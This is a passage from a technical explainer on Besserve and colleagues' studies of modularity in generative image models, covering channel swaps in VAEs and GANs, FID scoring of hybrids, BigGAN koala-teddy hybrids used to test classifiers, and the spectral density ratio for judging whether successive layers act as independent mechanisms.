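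This test supports the claim that the maps fall into three types, but it doesn't show that three is the true number of modules. Stability favours small numbers of clusters, since a single cluster would come out the same every time. Besserve and colleagues set *K* by hand, and they chose 3 partly because the templates were easy to interpret. The drop at four clusters might mean that the network has no fourth module, or only that a fourth one has no region to itself. Both runs also used the same trained network, so their agreement doesn't show whether a second VAE, trained from a different random start, would divide its channels the same way.

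Many of the 64 channels were not specialized. Some had maps that spread over regions from different clusters, such as hair and background. Leaving out these mixed channels gives purer groups, but Besserve and colleagues found that swapping the purer groups changed the picture less. This would make sense if some of the information about hair is in channels that also carry other information. In that case, a cluster can't include all the information about hair without including other information too.

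Hybrids from a second VAE, for which Besserve and colleagues divided β by ten, showed the same difficulty. Lowering β this way makes reconstructions of photographs sharper but portraits generated from random latent values somewhat worse. Image quality improved overall, but the hybrids looked slightly more artificial, and some showed both people's hair, one faintly laid over the other. If one cluster had held all the information about hair, swapping it would have removed the first person's hair completely.

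They also measured how the strength of a cluster's effect depends on its size. In the intermediate layer, the average change in the picture grew roughly in proportion to the number of channels swapped. This layer has 64 channels and the next has 32, so a cluster of a given size is a smaller share of the intermediate layer and had less effect there. The relationship was less regular in the layer closest to the image, where clusters of equal size could have quite different effects. A strong effect is therefore mostly a sign that a cluster is large, and the three clusters are distinguished by where they act.

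### Two GANs

Besserve and colleagues repeated the procedure on a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN with much the same layers as the VAE. Three clusters again gave the most stable templates, but these made less sense. One cluster covered the eyes, mouth and top of the head, another covered the rest of the face, and the third covered the sides of the picture, including both hair and background. These results are in the main text of the 2018 preprint and in an appendix of the published version.

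The hybrids from the DCGAN still looked good, which is awkward for the method because it means plausible hybrids don't require meaningful clusters. Swapping the eyes, mouth and crown apparently works as well as swapping the face. The visual quality of the VAE's hybrids is therefore weak evidence that its clusters match separate mechanisms in the world. The case for the VAE rests more on its templates matching things people have names for, which is a matter of judgement.

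The preprint also includes a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. These pictures aren't aligned, so a bird may be on the left in one and in the centre of another. Several influence maps clearly corresponded to the foreground object and others to the background, but the clustering was harder to adjust. Besserve and colleagues say that data without a fixed layout may need other ways to describe what a swap changes, and they suggest principal component analysis and its non-linear variants.

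The other face GAN was a pretrained BEGAN, a 2017 design that produces sharper portraits. Its generator has three blocks of convolutional layers, each followed by a step that enlarges the grids. It also has skip connections, which carry early values directly to later layers. Swapping channels in one layer was not enough for this model, so Besserve and colleagues swapped them in two successive layers.

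The skip connections are a likely reason. They can carry information about Original 1 around the altered layer and back into the computation further on. The theory rules this out by defining a layer as a set of variables that every path from the latent values to the image passes through. A single convolutional layer in BEGAN doesn't meet that definition if a skip connection bypasses it. If only that layer is swapped, later layers receive both the swapped values and the information carried by the skip connection.

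### Scoring the hybrids

For BEGAN, Besserve and colleagues checked the hybrids numerically as well as visually. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure how far the hybrids were from real photographs and from ordinary BEGAN samples. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID, which became the standard way to compare image generators.

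FID compares two sets of images. Each image goes through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Shortly before its final answer, this network reduces the image to 2,048 numbers. FID summarises each set of images by the mean *μ* of these numbers and by their covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance between the two sets is

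FID = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + Tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. If Inception produced only one number per image, the formula would reduce to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

Besserve and colleagues used 10,000 images of each kind and divided every distance by the FID between real photographs and ordinary BEGAN samples, so this FID equals 1.

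| Images | FID to real photographs | FID to ordinary samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BEGAN samples | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrids, cluster 0 swapped | 1.022 | 0.036 |
| Hybrids, cluster 1 swapped | 1.143 | 0.093 |
| Hybrids, cluster 2 swapped | 1.158 | 0.097 |

The hybrids were also close to each other, with distances between 0.045 and 0.099. Besserve and colleagues conclude that the hybrids are distributed much like ordinary samples and that swapping produces plausible images.

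These figures do suggest that swapping a cluster didn't leave patches or blur in most of the portraits, since the hybrids would then probably have scored much worse. Heusel and colleagues tested FID by adding noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to images, and by mixing ImageNet pictures into CelebA. FID rose steadily as the damage grew.

The distances are larger than they seem because the formula squares them. The square root of 0.097 is about 0.31, so without the squaring, the hybrids of cluster 2 are almost a third as far from ordinary samples as ordinary samples are from real photographs. For cluster 0, the ratio is about a fifth.

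Sampling error also makes small distances hard to interpret. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, scored one face generator several times, changing only the number of images. The FID was 8.31 with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, got an FID of 4.13 even for real images, when they compared 10,000 ImageNet photographs with the full ImageNet training set that they came from. Some of the distance between hybrids and ordinary samples may therefore come from the limited number of images. BEGAN's table gives only ratios, so this part can't be subtracted.

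The order of clusters 1 and 2 is also weak evidence of a real difference, because the gap between their scores (1.143 and 1.158) is small. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites an artificial example in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order. The gap between either score and 1.022 is more likely to be real.

A larger problem is that FID describes populations, while faithfulness concerns each hybrid. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) points out that the formula uses only averages, variances and covariances, and sets that look nothing alike can have the same values for all of these. Vashist and colleagues give the example of two different pentagons of points with the same mean and covariance, which have a distance of exactly zero.

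A simplified example shows how this could affect hybrids. Suppose Inception produced one number per image, and for ordinary samples this number was spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, giving a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now suppose 96 per cent of the hybrids score exactly 0, 2 per cent score 5 and 2 per cent score −5. Their mean and standard deviation are also 0 and 1, so the FID is zero, even though one hybrid in 25 is far outside the generator's normal range.

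The opposite error is also possible, because a perfect module can give a distance above zero. In the earlier model, skin and hair colour have a correlation of ½ because both depend on ancestry. Swapping hair between random people reduces this correlation to zero. If both colours have a variance of 1, the FID between the original population and the hybrids is about 0.14, even if every hybrid is a person the generator could have produced. The values of 0.036 to 0.097 for BEGAN might reflect a harmless loss of correlation like this, a minority of ruined portraits, or some of each.

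FID is also poorly suited to faces. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so Inception never had to learn what a face should look like. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped the parts of generated portraits that affect FID most and found them mostly outside the face, where the network detects things like seat belts and bow ties. If this carries over to BEGAN's portraits, a swap that distorts the eyes could raise FID less than one that produces an odd collar.

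The FID table covers real photographs, ordinary samples and hybrids from the three clusters. Its main omission is hybrids from randomly chosen groups of channels of the same size. If those scored just as well, the low distances would show that BEGAN tolerates swaps in general, and we would learn nothing about the clusters from them. The DCGAN's odd clusters also produced good-looking hybrids, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

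Testing hybrids one by one would come closer to the definition. Vashist and colleagues propose measuring the distance from each generated image to the most similar real one, and in their examples the images with larger distances look less realistic. An experimenter could similarly measure the distance from each hybrid to the nearest ordinary sample and inspect the outliers. Some outliers would still be faithful, because a combination that the generator rarely produces may have no close neighbour among 10,000 samples. The experimenter could therefore search for a latent input that reproduces the outlier. Finding one would prove that the hybrid is faithful, but a failed search would not prove that it is unfaithful, since the right input might exist but be hard to find.

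## BigGAN on ImageNet: mixing objects and backgrounds across classes

Portraits are an easy case because they all have the same parts in nearly the same places. To try swapping on more varied pictures, Besserve and colleagues used BigGAN-deep-256 with its published weights and no further training. The model generates 256-by-256-pixel pictures in any of ImageNet's thousand categories.

BigGAN is a conditional GAN, so it takes a class label, such as "koala", along with its latent variables. Original 1 and Original 2 can therefore come from different classes, which allows hybrids such as a cross between a koala and a teddy bear. As with the faces, the experimenters sorted channels into three clusters by which part of the image they affect and swapped one cluster at a time.

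Sorting by location is riskier here because ImageNet photographs aren't aligned. The argument for the clustering requires each module to have some region to itself. Besserve and colleagues give the example of pictures whose borders never belong to the object and whose centre never belongs to the background. Many ImageNet photographs roughly fit this description, but a close-up in which a koala fills the frame does not.

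### Routes around the swap

BigGAN's generator has twelve blocks, each with four convolutional layers. Information can bypass the layer where the experimenter makes the swap through two kinds of route. In a plain chain of layers, all the information in the final image would pass through that layer.

One is the skip connection, which carries a block's input past its four layers and adds it to their output. Suppose a number enters a block as 3 for Original 1 and 7 for Original 2, and the four layers add 1 and 2 respectively. The block then outputs 4 and 9. Swapping values inside the block changes only the added part, so the hybrid gets 3 + 2 = 5, which is much closer to Original 1's output than to Original 2's.

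The other route starts at the generator's input. Every block receives the latent values and the class label directly, and uses them to set a scale and an offset for its channels. In a hybrid, every block receives Original 1's latent values and label. If Original 1 is a koala, the channels taken from the teddy bear pass through later layers whose scales and offsets are still set by the koala's latent values and label.

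These direct inputs visibly affect the picture. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) kept BigGAN's class label fixed and replaced the latent values only from a chosen layer onwards. Starting at an early layer changed the whole image, while starting at layer 8 made smaller, more local changes, mostly in colour and texture, that were similar for dogs and churches. Swapping channels in one block leaves all of these direct inputs as they were in Original 1.

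This probably explains why, as with BEGAN, Besserve and colleagues got better hybrids by swapping channels in two successive layers of a block than in one.

The direct inputs also mean that BigGAN's clusters can't be exact modules. In the theory, a layer must include every path to the image, so here it includes the scales and offsets that later blocks compute from the latent values and the label. There are thousands of these but only 128 latent values, so the scales and offsets almost certainly determine the latent values and the label, and therefore every channel in the swapped block. This rules out exact modules before the last direct input, except for channels that never vary. Good and even faithful hybrids are still possible, as they were for the diagonal band with the clipped output.

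### Koalas, teddy bears and two birds

The main examples come from block 7. For the easier pair, a cock and an ostrich, a swap could change the background while leaving the bird much the same. The koala and the teddy bear are harder to combine, since one is an animal and the other a toy. One swap produced a teddy bear in a tree. Another produced what Besserve and colleagues call a "teddy-koala", with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour, in front of a plain indoor background that looks like wood.

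The teddy-koala fits poorly with the idea that clusters separate objects from backgrounds. Its texture comes from one original and its colour from the other, so the swap divided the object itself. This division may be sensible, since toys come in many colours, but a user who wanted a koala indoors would ask for a different one.

Larger collections of hybrids cover blocks 4 to 7, and the results depend on the block. For the koala and the teddy bear, swaps in block 4 rendered the object's texture well, but one of the three clusters in block 6 gave visibly poorer pictures. For the birds, swapping one cluster in block 5 produced a bird that mixed the two shapes, while swaps in block 7 could leave the bird nearly unchanged. The closer the block is to the output, the less the hybrid's pixels differ from those of an original. An experimenter therefore has to choose both the block and the cluster,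 and the theory doesn't determine either choice.

These pictures show that swapping channels in a large pretrained generator can produce coherent combinations of two classes. How often this works is unknown, because the koala and teddy bear and the two birds were selected from roughly half a million possible pairs, and the paper reports no success rate for either pair. The paper's FID scores cover only BEGAN. As with the faces, the paper also doesn't compare these results with swaps of randomly chosen groups of channels.

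### Testing classifiers

Besserve and colleagues also used the koala and teddy hybrids to test image classifiers, networks that name the object in a picture. A classifier that calls a teddy bear a koala because the bear is in a tree has relied on the background. They tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet and NASNet.

For each block, the paper reports how often a classifier recognised one of the original classes, counting only the class it recognised more often, "koala" or "teddy". This rate tended to rise towards the output, as one would expect if the hybrids there are almost copies of an original. The classifiers differed clearly at blocks 5 and 6, where Inception-ResNet did best.

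A separate table lists the answers for three hybrids. According to its caption, the hybrids are roughly teddy bears in a koala's surroundings, "teddy" is the right answer, and NASNet is more robust than the other classifiers. The last two columns here score the same answers both ways.

| Classifier | Hybrid 1 | Hybrid 2 | Hybrid 3 | "Teddy" answers | Answers for its more frequent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
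| ResNet-50 | koala | koala | koala | 0 | 3 |
| Inception-v3 | koala | koala | teddy | 1 | 2 |
| NASNet | koala | teddy | teddy | 2 | 2 |
| Inception-ResNet | koala | teddy | koala | 1 | 2 |

Inception-ResNet does best in the main text and NASNet does best in the caption, but the two use different measures. ResNet-50 gave the same answer every time, so it ranks last if only "teddy" counts and first if the more frequent class counts. The rate in the main text therefore measures whether the classifier still recognises a hybrid as one of its originals, not whether it ignores the background.

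Three pictures are also far too few to rank four classifiers, and NASNet leads by only one picture. Four of the twelve answers were "teddy". If every classifier had the same one-in-three chance of giving that answer to each picture, independently of the others, one would still finish alone in first place about 54 per cent of the time.

"Teddy" may not be the right answer. A hybrid can have a koala's colour as well as its tree, so a classifier that answers "koala" may be responding to the object. The caption's claim that an ideal classifier ignores context is also debatable, since "koala" is a reasonable guess for a blurred, furry, grey thing in a tree. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025), Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas compare classifiers that see the whole picture with classifiers that see only the object. Each kind loses accuracy in some situations, because a background helps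 identify an unclear object in a familiar place but misleads when the place is unusual. Combining the two predictions came close to the better one across a wide range of tests.

### Confidence and texture

Besserve and colleagues also measured how uncertain ResNet-50 was about each hybrid. They took the ten classes that ranked highest across all the hybrids, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

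*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability, 1 if "koala" and "teddy" have half each, and about 3.3 if all ten classes are equally likely.

For the koala and the teddy bear, entropy was higher for the poor cluster in block 6 and much lower for swaps in block 4. The caption is inconsistent about which column of the plot shows which block, so one of these results may be matched to the wrong block. For the birds, entropy was high for the cluster in block 5 that mixed the two shapes. Entropy rose where the pictures looked worse or more ambiguous to people, which makes it an easy first check on hybrids.

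However, this check only measures the classifier's confidence, and a classifier can be confident and wrong. Rescaling the probabilities over the ten classes also hides some uncertainty. If ResNet-50 gave "koala" a probability of 5 per cent and spread the other 95 per cent over classes outside the ten, the rescaled entropy would be 0.

Since block 4 rendered the texture of objects well and gave low entropy, Besserve and colleagues suggest that texture is key to the classifier's decision. This fitted a common view of convolutional networks at the time, but later evidence suggests that texture matters less. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) damaged one kind of information at a time in 800 ImageNet pictures. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28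 per cent when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes such as eyes and ears. Block 4 may have preserved these small shapes along with the fur, and the entropy scores can't separate the effects of the two.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026), a much larger study, gives an idea of what a proper test of backgrounds requires. The researchers cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto 260 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They made 953,862 pictures and tested 35 models, including Inception-v3 and a ResNet-50. They measured how badly an object and a background matched by the distance between the object's class and the class originally in the scene, averaged over ten trained classifiers. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the worst matches than for the best, depending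 on the model.

All 35 models show the effect that the hybrids were meant to reveal, but only on average. For about three in ten backgrounds, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew, so a test with a single background, such as one koala's tree, could easily show the opposite trend.

With pasting, the right answer is known because the object keeps its own pixels, apart from small adjustments. Pasting leaves a visible edge around the object, but the decline hardly changed when Bersch and colleagues controlled for edges in a separate sample of 30,000 pictures. BigGAN's hybrids can blend an object into its surroundings without a visible edge, but the blending may also change the object. Another approach is to train a generator with separate parts for shape, texture and background, so the experimenter knows which class each part came from.

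### Novelty and faithfulness

A teddy bear in a tree is useful for testing a classifier because it is unusual, but a strictly faithful hybrid is always an image the generator could already produce. This conflict is partly resolved if the hybrid only has to be new to the training data, or rare. BigGAN may be able to draw a teddy bear in a tree from the label "teddy" and some unlikely latent values. If one in a million of its teddy bears sat in a tree, a user sampling at random would need about a million pictures to find one. A swap would need three, two originals and a hybrid, and the hybrid would be both faithful and useful.

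The other possibility is that no input to BigGAN produces this picture. Generators do seem to have such gaps. In StyleGAN2, a later generator, Härkönen and colleagues found a direction in the internal values that adds wrinkles to adult faces but has almost no effect on a child's. They call such cases "disallowed combinations". Making a car sportier also tended to put it on an open road, while family cars appeared in woods or city streets, probably because advertisements show them there. BigGAN might similarly link koalas to trees.

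The swap that put a teddy bear in a tree was a success, but it was unfaithful if the resulting image is outside BigGAN's range. Better training could even make such hybrids less faithful. Besserve and colleagues describe matching the generator's range to the range of the data as a major goal of training. If the data contained no teddy bears in trees, the same useful picture would be outside the range of a generator that fully reached this goal, and so would count as unfaithful.

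Faithfulness is therefore the wrong test for someone who wants new pictures, since it would reject the most original ones. But the DCGAN's odd clusters showed that judging by visual quality is also wrong when the goal is to find modules. The quality of a picture outside the generator's range depends on the later layers, and *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* concludes that a decoder's design must be restricted to make this kind of extrapolation possible. BigGAN has no such restriction. Its later convolutions mix all the channels they receive, so a good picture of a teddy bear in a tree doesn't guarantee that other combinations of object and background will look good.

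## Stretching and recolouring: are successive layers independent mechanisms?

Swapping channels tests whether the parts of a single layer can vary separately. The teddy bear in a tree also raised the question of how later layers handle values they never received in training. *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, by Besserve and colleagues, treats each layer as a mechanism and examines whether the next layer still works when one is altered. If it does, the paper calls the result extrapolation, because the altered generator makes plausible pictures unlike those in its training data.

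### Fluorescent hair

The first demonstration uses a VAE trained on CelebA, where fluorescent hair is very rare. Besserve and colleagues clustered influence maps to find the channels in the last hidden layer that control hair. A final convolution computes each pixel's red, green and blue values as weighted sums of the nearby channel values, with separate weights for each colour. Besserve and colleagues changed only the weights applied to the hair channels. The new portraits had fluorescent hair, but the haircuts kept their shape because earlier layers determine it.

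Suppose a hair channel is 1 where there is hair and 0 elsewhere, and its weights for red, green and blue are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which makes brown. Changing the weights to 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 turns the same area bright green. This edit changes the hair in every portrait because the weights are shared, whereas a swap overwrites values for one portrait. Recolouring needs no labelled examples of green hair. Besserve and colleagues suggest using the recoloured portraits to train classifiers, which may otherwise fail on photographs of people with unusual hair.

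Recolouring is about the easiest test for a generator, because no later layer has to process the altered values. Besserve and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on how images encode colour. An edit deeper in the network is riskier because later layers must process the result. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, from 2020, made such edits in larger GANs by treating a layer as an associative memory, a table that maps each key to a value. Changing one entry changed a rule for all of the GAN's images.

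### The eye generator

To study deeper edits, Besserve and colleagues invented a generator with two convolutional layers. A convolution stamps a copy of a small pattern, called the kernel, at every marked position in its input. The generator's input is a blank picture with one marked pixel in a random place. The first layer turns this pixel into two dots some distance apart, and the second stamps an eye on each dot. The first kernel therefore sets the distance between the eyes, and the second sets their shape. Stretching the first kernel sideways should give faces with wider-set eyes, a natural way for faces to differ.

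A version with a single row of pixels shows what can go wrong. Let the kernels be

first layer: 1 0 0 0 1

second layer: 1 2 1

Together they draw the row 1 2 1 0 1 2 1, which is two eyes with a gap between them. But the eye 1 2 1 is also what results from stamping the pattern 1 1 onto 1 1. Half of the work of drawing an eye can therefore move into the first layer:

first layer: 1 1 0 0 1 1

second layer: 1 1

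This pair draws exactly the same row, so it fits the data equally well. Now stretch the first kernel to twice its width by moving each entry twice as far from the left end and filling the gaps with zeros. The generators now draw

original pair: 1 2 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 1

alternative pair: 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1

The original moves the eyes apart and keeps their shape. The alternative smears each eye into a flat bar, because its first layer contains part of the eye's shape as well as the distance between the eyes.

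The same construction works for any two layers. If a reversible operation is added to the end of the first layer and undone at the start of the second, the output stays the same. Besserve and colleagues prove that if both layers are invertible and the data determine the overall function, every solution that fits the data arises in this way. They also prove, for the one-dimensional model, that stretching produces the same family of pictures in a solution as in the true generator only if the solution's kernels are the true ones, apart from a constant factor that multiplies one layer and divides the other. Almost any error in how a solution splits the function between the layers will therefore show up under some stretch.

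### Genericity

Nobody knows the true layers behind photographs of faces, so a practical test has to work without them. Besserve and colleagues took theirs from the 2017 paper with the red triangle and the yellow square, and generalised it using a group of transformations and a contrast. A group is a set of transformations in which combining any two gives another in the set, and each can be undone. A contrast is a single number computed from the output. For the shapes, the group consists of the rotations of the yellow square, and the contrast is the number of straight lines.

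For a generator, the experimenter applies random transformations from the group to the first layer, runs the second layer as usual, and computes

generic ratio = contrast of the actual output / average contrast after a random transformation

A ratio of 1 means that the actual pair of layers is typical of the pairs that random transformations produce. Besserve and colleagues call such a pair generic with respect to the group. A ratio far from 1 suggests that one layer is specially fitted to the other. This would violate the second reading of the principle of independent mechanisms, which forbids shared information. The framework covers adding a constant to a channel, which can be undone, but not setting the channel to a constant, which erases its old value.

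In the 2017 paper, Besserve and colleagues tested generic ratios on simulated data, where the right answer was known. In one experiment, they generated points in five clusters and tried to recover the clusters with two standard algorithms. The ratio ranged from about 0.98 to 1.1 when an algorithm failed, and varied much less when it succeeded. A ratio of 1.1 therefore indicated failure, but a ratio of 1 could occur with either outcome.

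### The spectral density ratio

For the eye generator, the group consists of sideways stretches and the contrast is the power of the picture. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its power is the average of their squared amplitudes. Besserve and colleagues leave out the frequency zero, which only sets the overall brightness. Describing pictures by frequency makes convolution simple, because each layer just multiplies the amplitude at each frequency by some factor. If the factors are *a* for the first layer and *b* for the second, the generic ratio becomes

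*ρ* = mean(*a*²*b*²) / (mean(*a*²) × mean(*b*²))

This is the spectral density ratio, which is the actual power divided by the average power over all stretches of the first layer. The ratio takes this simple form because stretching a kernel moves its frequencies around. Besserve and colleagues stretch kernels by multiplying positions modulo a prime, which makes every stretch reversible and moves each frequency to every possible place equally often.

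Four frequencies are enough for an example. Let

*a* = (1, 2, 1, 2)

*b* = (1, 1, 2, 2)

The output amplitudes are (1, 2, 2, 4), and their squares average 6.25. The squares of *a* and of *b* each average 2.5, so the denominator is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 and *ρ* = 1.

Now suppose that training replaces both lists with the square root of their product, (1, √2, √2, 2). The output amplitudes are still (1, 2, 2, 4), so the fit to the data is unchanged. But the squared entries of each list now average 2.25, so the denominator is about 5.06 and *ρ* rises to about 1.23.

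With four frequencies, the prime is 5 and there are four stretches, including the one that changes nothing. Stretching by *g* moves the entry at position *u* of the first list to position *g* × *u*, modulo 5. The table gives the resulting output power.

| Stretch *g* | *a* after the stretch | Power, original pair | Power, square-root pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | (1, 2, 1, 2) | 6.25 | 6.25 |
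| 2 | (1, 1, 2, 2) | 8.5 | 5 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | (2, 1, 2, 1) | 6.25 | 4 |
| Average | | 6.25 | 5.06 |

Stretching the square-root pair always reduces its power, because its two layers have their strongest frequencies in the same places and stretching moves them out of alignment. In the original pair, some stretches increase the power and others reduce it, and the changes cancel on average.

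The ratio also gives the expected answer for the one-row eyes. If frequency zero is included, each average is the sum of the squared entries of a row. The squared entries of the output 1 2 1 0 1 2 1 sum to 12. Those of the original kernels sum to 2 and 6, so the ratio is 12/(2 × 6) = 1. Those of the alternative kernels sum to 4 and 2, so the ratio is 12/(4 × 2) = 1.5. On a row of 25 pixels, leaving out frequency zero changes the ratios to about 0.92 and 1.47.

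A ratio far from 1 is evidence against a pair of layers, but a ratio of 1 doesn't show that the layers are right. Suppose we swap the original lists, so that the first layer has (1, 1, 2, 2) and the second has (1, 2, 1, 2). The fit is unchanged and the ratio is still 1. However, the stretch with *g* = 2 now gives a power of 4 instead of 8.5, so the two generators react to the same intervention in opposite ways.

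### Why 1 should be the normal value

The ratio comes from work on time series, where researchers used it to decide which of two signals causes the other. Besserve, Shajarisales and colleagues (2021) gave it a firmer basis in *Cause-effect inference through spectral independence in linear dynamical systems*. They assume that the weights of a linear filter are drawn at random, with no preferred direction and independently of the input signal. For a filter with many weights, the ratio is then very likely to be close to 1.

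The forward and backward ratios multiply to less than 1 unless the filter scales all frequencies equally, so if the forward ratio is 1, the backward ratio, from effect to cause, must be smaller. In the example with four frequencies, undoing the second layer means dividing by *b*, and the backward ratio is 2.5/(6.25 × 0.625) = 0.64. Someone with only the two signals could therefore guess the direction of causation by choosing the one with the larger ratio.

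This argument depends on a sensible idea of what counts as a typical signal. Besserve and colleagues tested the method on recordings from two areas of the rat hippocampus, one of which is known to drive the other. Brain signals have much less power at high frequencies, so they first rescaled the frequencies to even this out, which raised average accuracy from 69.0 to 82.8 per cent. Photographs also have most of their power at low frequencies, which raises the same difficulty for image generators. Two layers that both favour coarse detail will score above 1 even if the only link between them is that both help produce images.

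### Drift during training

Further training could undo a good division of work between a generator's layers. Besserve and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, does this in a simplified version of their model. This method adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on the error for a small random batch of examples.

The reason is visible at a single frequency. Let *c* be the amplitude that the data call for, so the error is *e* = *c* − *ab*. To reduce ½*e*², a step of size *η* adds *ηeb* to *a* and *ηea* to *b*. After the step,

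new *a*² − new *b*² = (*a*² − *b*²) × (1 − *η*²*e*²)

The terms proportional to *η* cancel. As long as the steps are small, the remaining term shrinks the gap between *a*² and *b*² slightly at every step, whether the error is positive or negative. With *η* = 0.1 and a typical error of 0.5, the gap shrinks by 0.25 per cent per step and halves in about 280 steps.

The best-fitting *c* varies from batch to batch, so some error always remains, and the gap keeps closing long after the fit has stopped improving, until *a* and *b* both equal √*c*. If *c* were the same for every batch, the error would soon vanish and the gap would stop closing. The end point is the square-root pair from the example, whose ratio is mean(*c*²)/mean(*c*)². This is above 1 unless all output frequencies are equally strong.

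Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved a much more general version, which applies whenever multiplying one set of weights by a positive number and dividing another set by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. In their simulation of the simplest case, *u*² − *w*² stayed constant under noiseless gradient descent, fell to zero under stochastic gradient descent, and grew without limit under gradient descent with ordinary random noise added. The effect therefore depends on the specific noise from sampling batches. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) extends the analysis to other symmetries and also concludes that, without weight decay, the gradient noise of different layers should balance at the end of training.

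Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also pushes *a* and *b* towards being equal, because for a fixed product *ab*, the sum *a*² + *b*² is smallest when they are equal. Ziyin and colleagues show that the penalty adds to the rate at which the gap closes.

Their theorem covers networks with ReLU units, but it doesn't show that the spectral ratio will rise in them or, by extension, in real generators. In the purely linear model, each frequency can be rescaled separately, and this lets the two layers develop the same strong frequencies. ReLU acts on pixel values and mixes frequencies, so a ReLU network normally allows only the rescaling of a whole channel. Multiplying a channel's incoming weights by 2 and halving its outgoing weights changes neither the output nor *ρ*, because the factors cancel. The balancing that Ziyin and colleagues prove for ReLU networks would therefore leave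 the spectral ratio unchanged. Some other drift may still raise the ratio, but neither theory shows that it does.

### Stretching faces

Besserve and colleagues looked for the same effects in a VAE trained on CelebA. They stretched all the channel maps of one hidden layer horizontally by a factor of 1.5, ran the remaining layers as usual, and compared the result with the ordinary portrait stretched by the same factor. If the later layers can process stretched maps, the two pictures should be similar.

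Even in an ideal generator, stretching a layer and stretching the finished picture should not always give the same result. In the eye generator, stretching the first layer moves the eyes apart without widening them, whereas stretching the finished picture does both. A mismatch at an early layer could therefore mean that the network separates layout from shape, which is desirable. This explanation hardly applies at the fine layer, the last hidden layer before the image, because only one small convolution remains, and stretching its input should have almost the same effect as stretching its output.

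The results for the fine layer support the theory most clearly. Stretching this layer of the VAE caused a smaller error after 10,000 training iterations than after 50,000. The additional training had made the last two layers more dependent on each other, as the drift argument predicts. When Besserve and colleagues added a penalty during training that pushed the spectral ratio towards 1, the distortion was smaller.

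The growth may also have occurred because a VAE's portraits usually become sharper with training, and small misalignments produce larger pixel errors in a sharp picture than in a blurred one. The comparison with the penalty is better evidence, because the penalty changes the training objective directly, but it could also have made the pictures smoother. Measuring the error in pictures of equal sharpness would control for this.

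Another problem is that Besserve and colleagues trained the VAE with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's update by a running average of that weight's recent gradients. Adam can remove the drift in the toy model. In the extreme case where every update has the same size and only its sign depends on the gradient, positive *a* and *b* always rise or fall together by the same amount, so *a* − *b* never shrinks. Adam lies somewhere between this extreme and plain gradient descent. The growing error in the VAE may have a different cause from the drift in the theory, even though both make layers harder to alter separately.

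In runs of the toy model, the penalty helped only temporarily. The pair of lists that trade places suggests one reason, which is that many solutions have a ratio of exactly 1. The penalty rules out the square-root pair, but because it controls only a single average, it doesn't favour the true pair or keep training from moving among these solutions.

Besserve and colleagues also compared the ratios in the VAE's decoder and encoder. The decoder's ratios clustered near 1, while the encoder's were widely spread. This fits the idea that generation follows the causal direction and encoding runs against it, so only the decoder's layers look like mechanisms chosen separately.

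However, the fit is loose because the theory predicts ratios below 1 for the exact inverse of a linear filter, while a VAE's encoder is a separate non-linear network with its own weights and training signal. The encoder's ratios could be widely spread for reasons unrelated to causation. The decoder's result also fits slightly poorly with the drift argument, which predicts ratios above 1 after long training. If the decoder's ratios stay near 1 while its fine layer becomes less robust to stretching, the ratio doesn't capture everything that goes wrong.

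The data also don't determine which group of transformations to use. Besserve and colleagues describe the choice as an assumption that depends on the application. Stretching suits faces because the distance between the eyes varies, but it would be odd to expect a generator of pictures of printed text or playing cards to handle a horizontal stretch. A network could therefore be generic for stretches and not for rotations, and neither result would establish that its layers are independent mechanisms in general.

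### Larger generators

No published study appears to have measured the spectral ratio in a larger generator. The formula is also hard to apply to current models. It needs fixed filters with a response at each frequency, whereas a transformer recalculates how its positions influence one another for every input. Researchers have instead stretched, shrunk and rotated the internal maps of larger models and looked at the results, mostly for artistic purposes.

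*Network Bending* (Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson, 2021) does this with StyleGAN2. It sorts each layer's channels into a few clusters by where the channels are active, then inserts a transformation that acts on one cluster. One example shrinks the maps of an eye cluster in the fifth layer to 0.6 of their size, which is close to the intervention that the eye generator was built to study. The paper shows before and after pictures but doesn't measure how much the rest of the face changed. Its aim was to move the model away from its training data, so a strange face counted as a success. *Explainability-in-Action* (2025) describes similar operations for diffusion models built on the U-Net, an older convolutional design.

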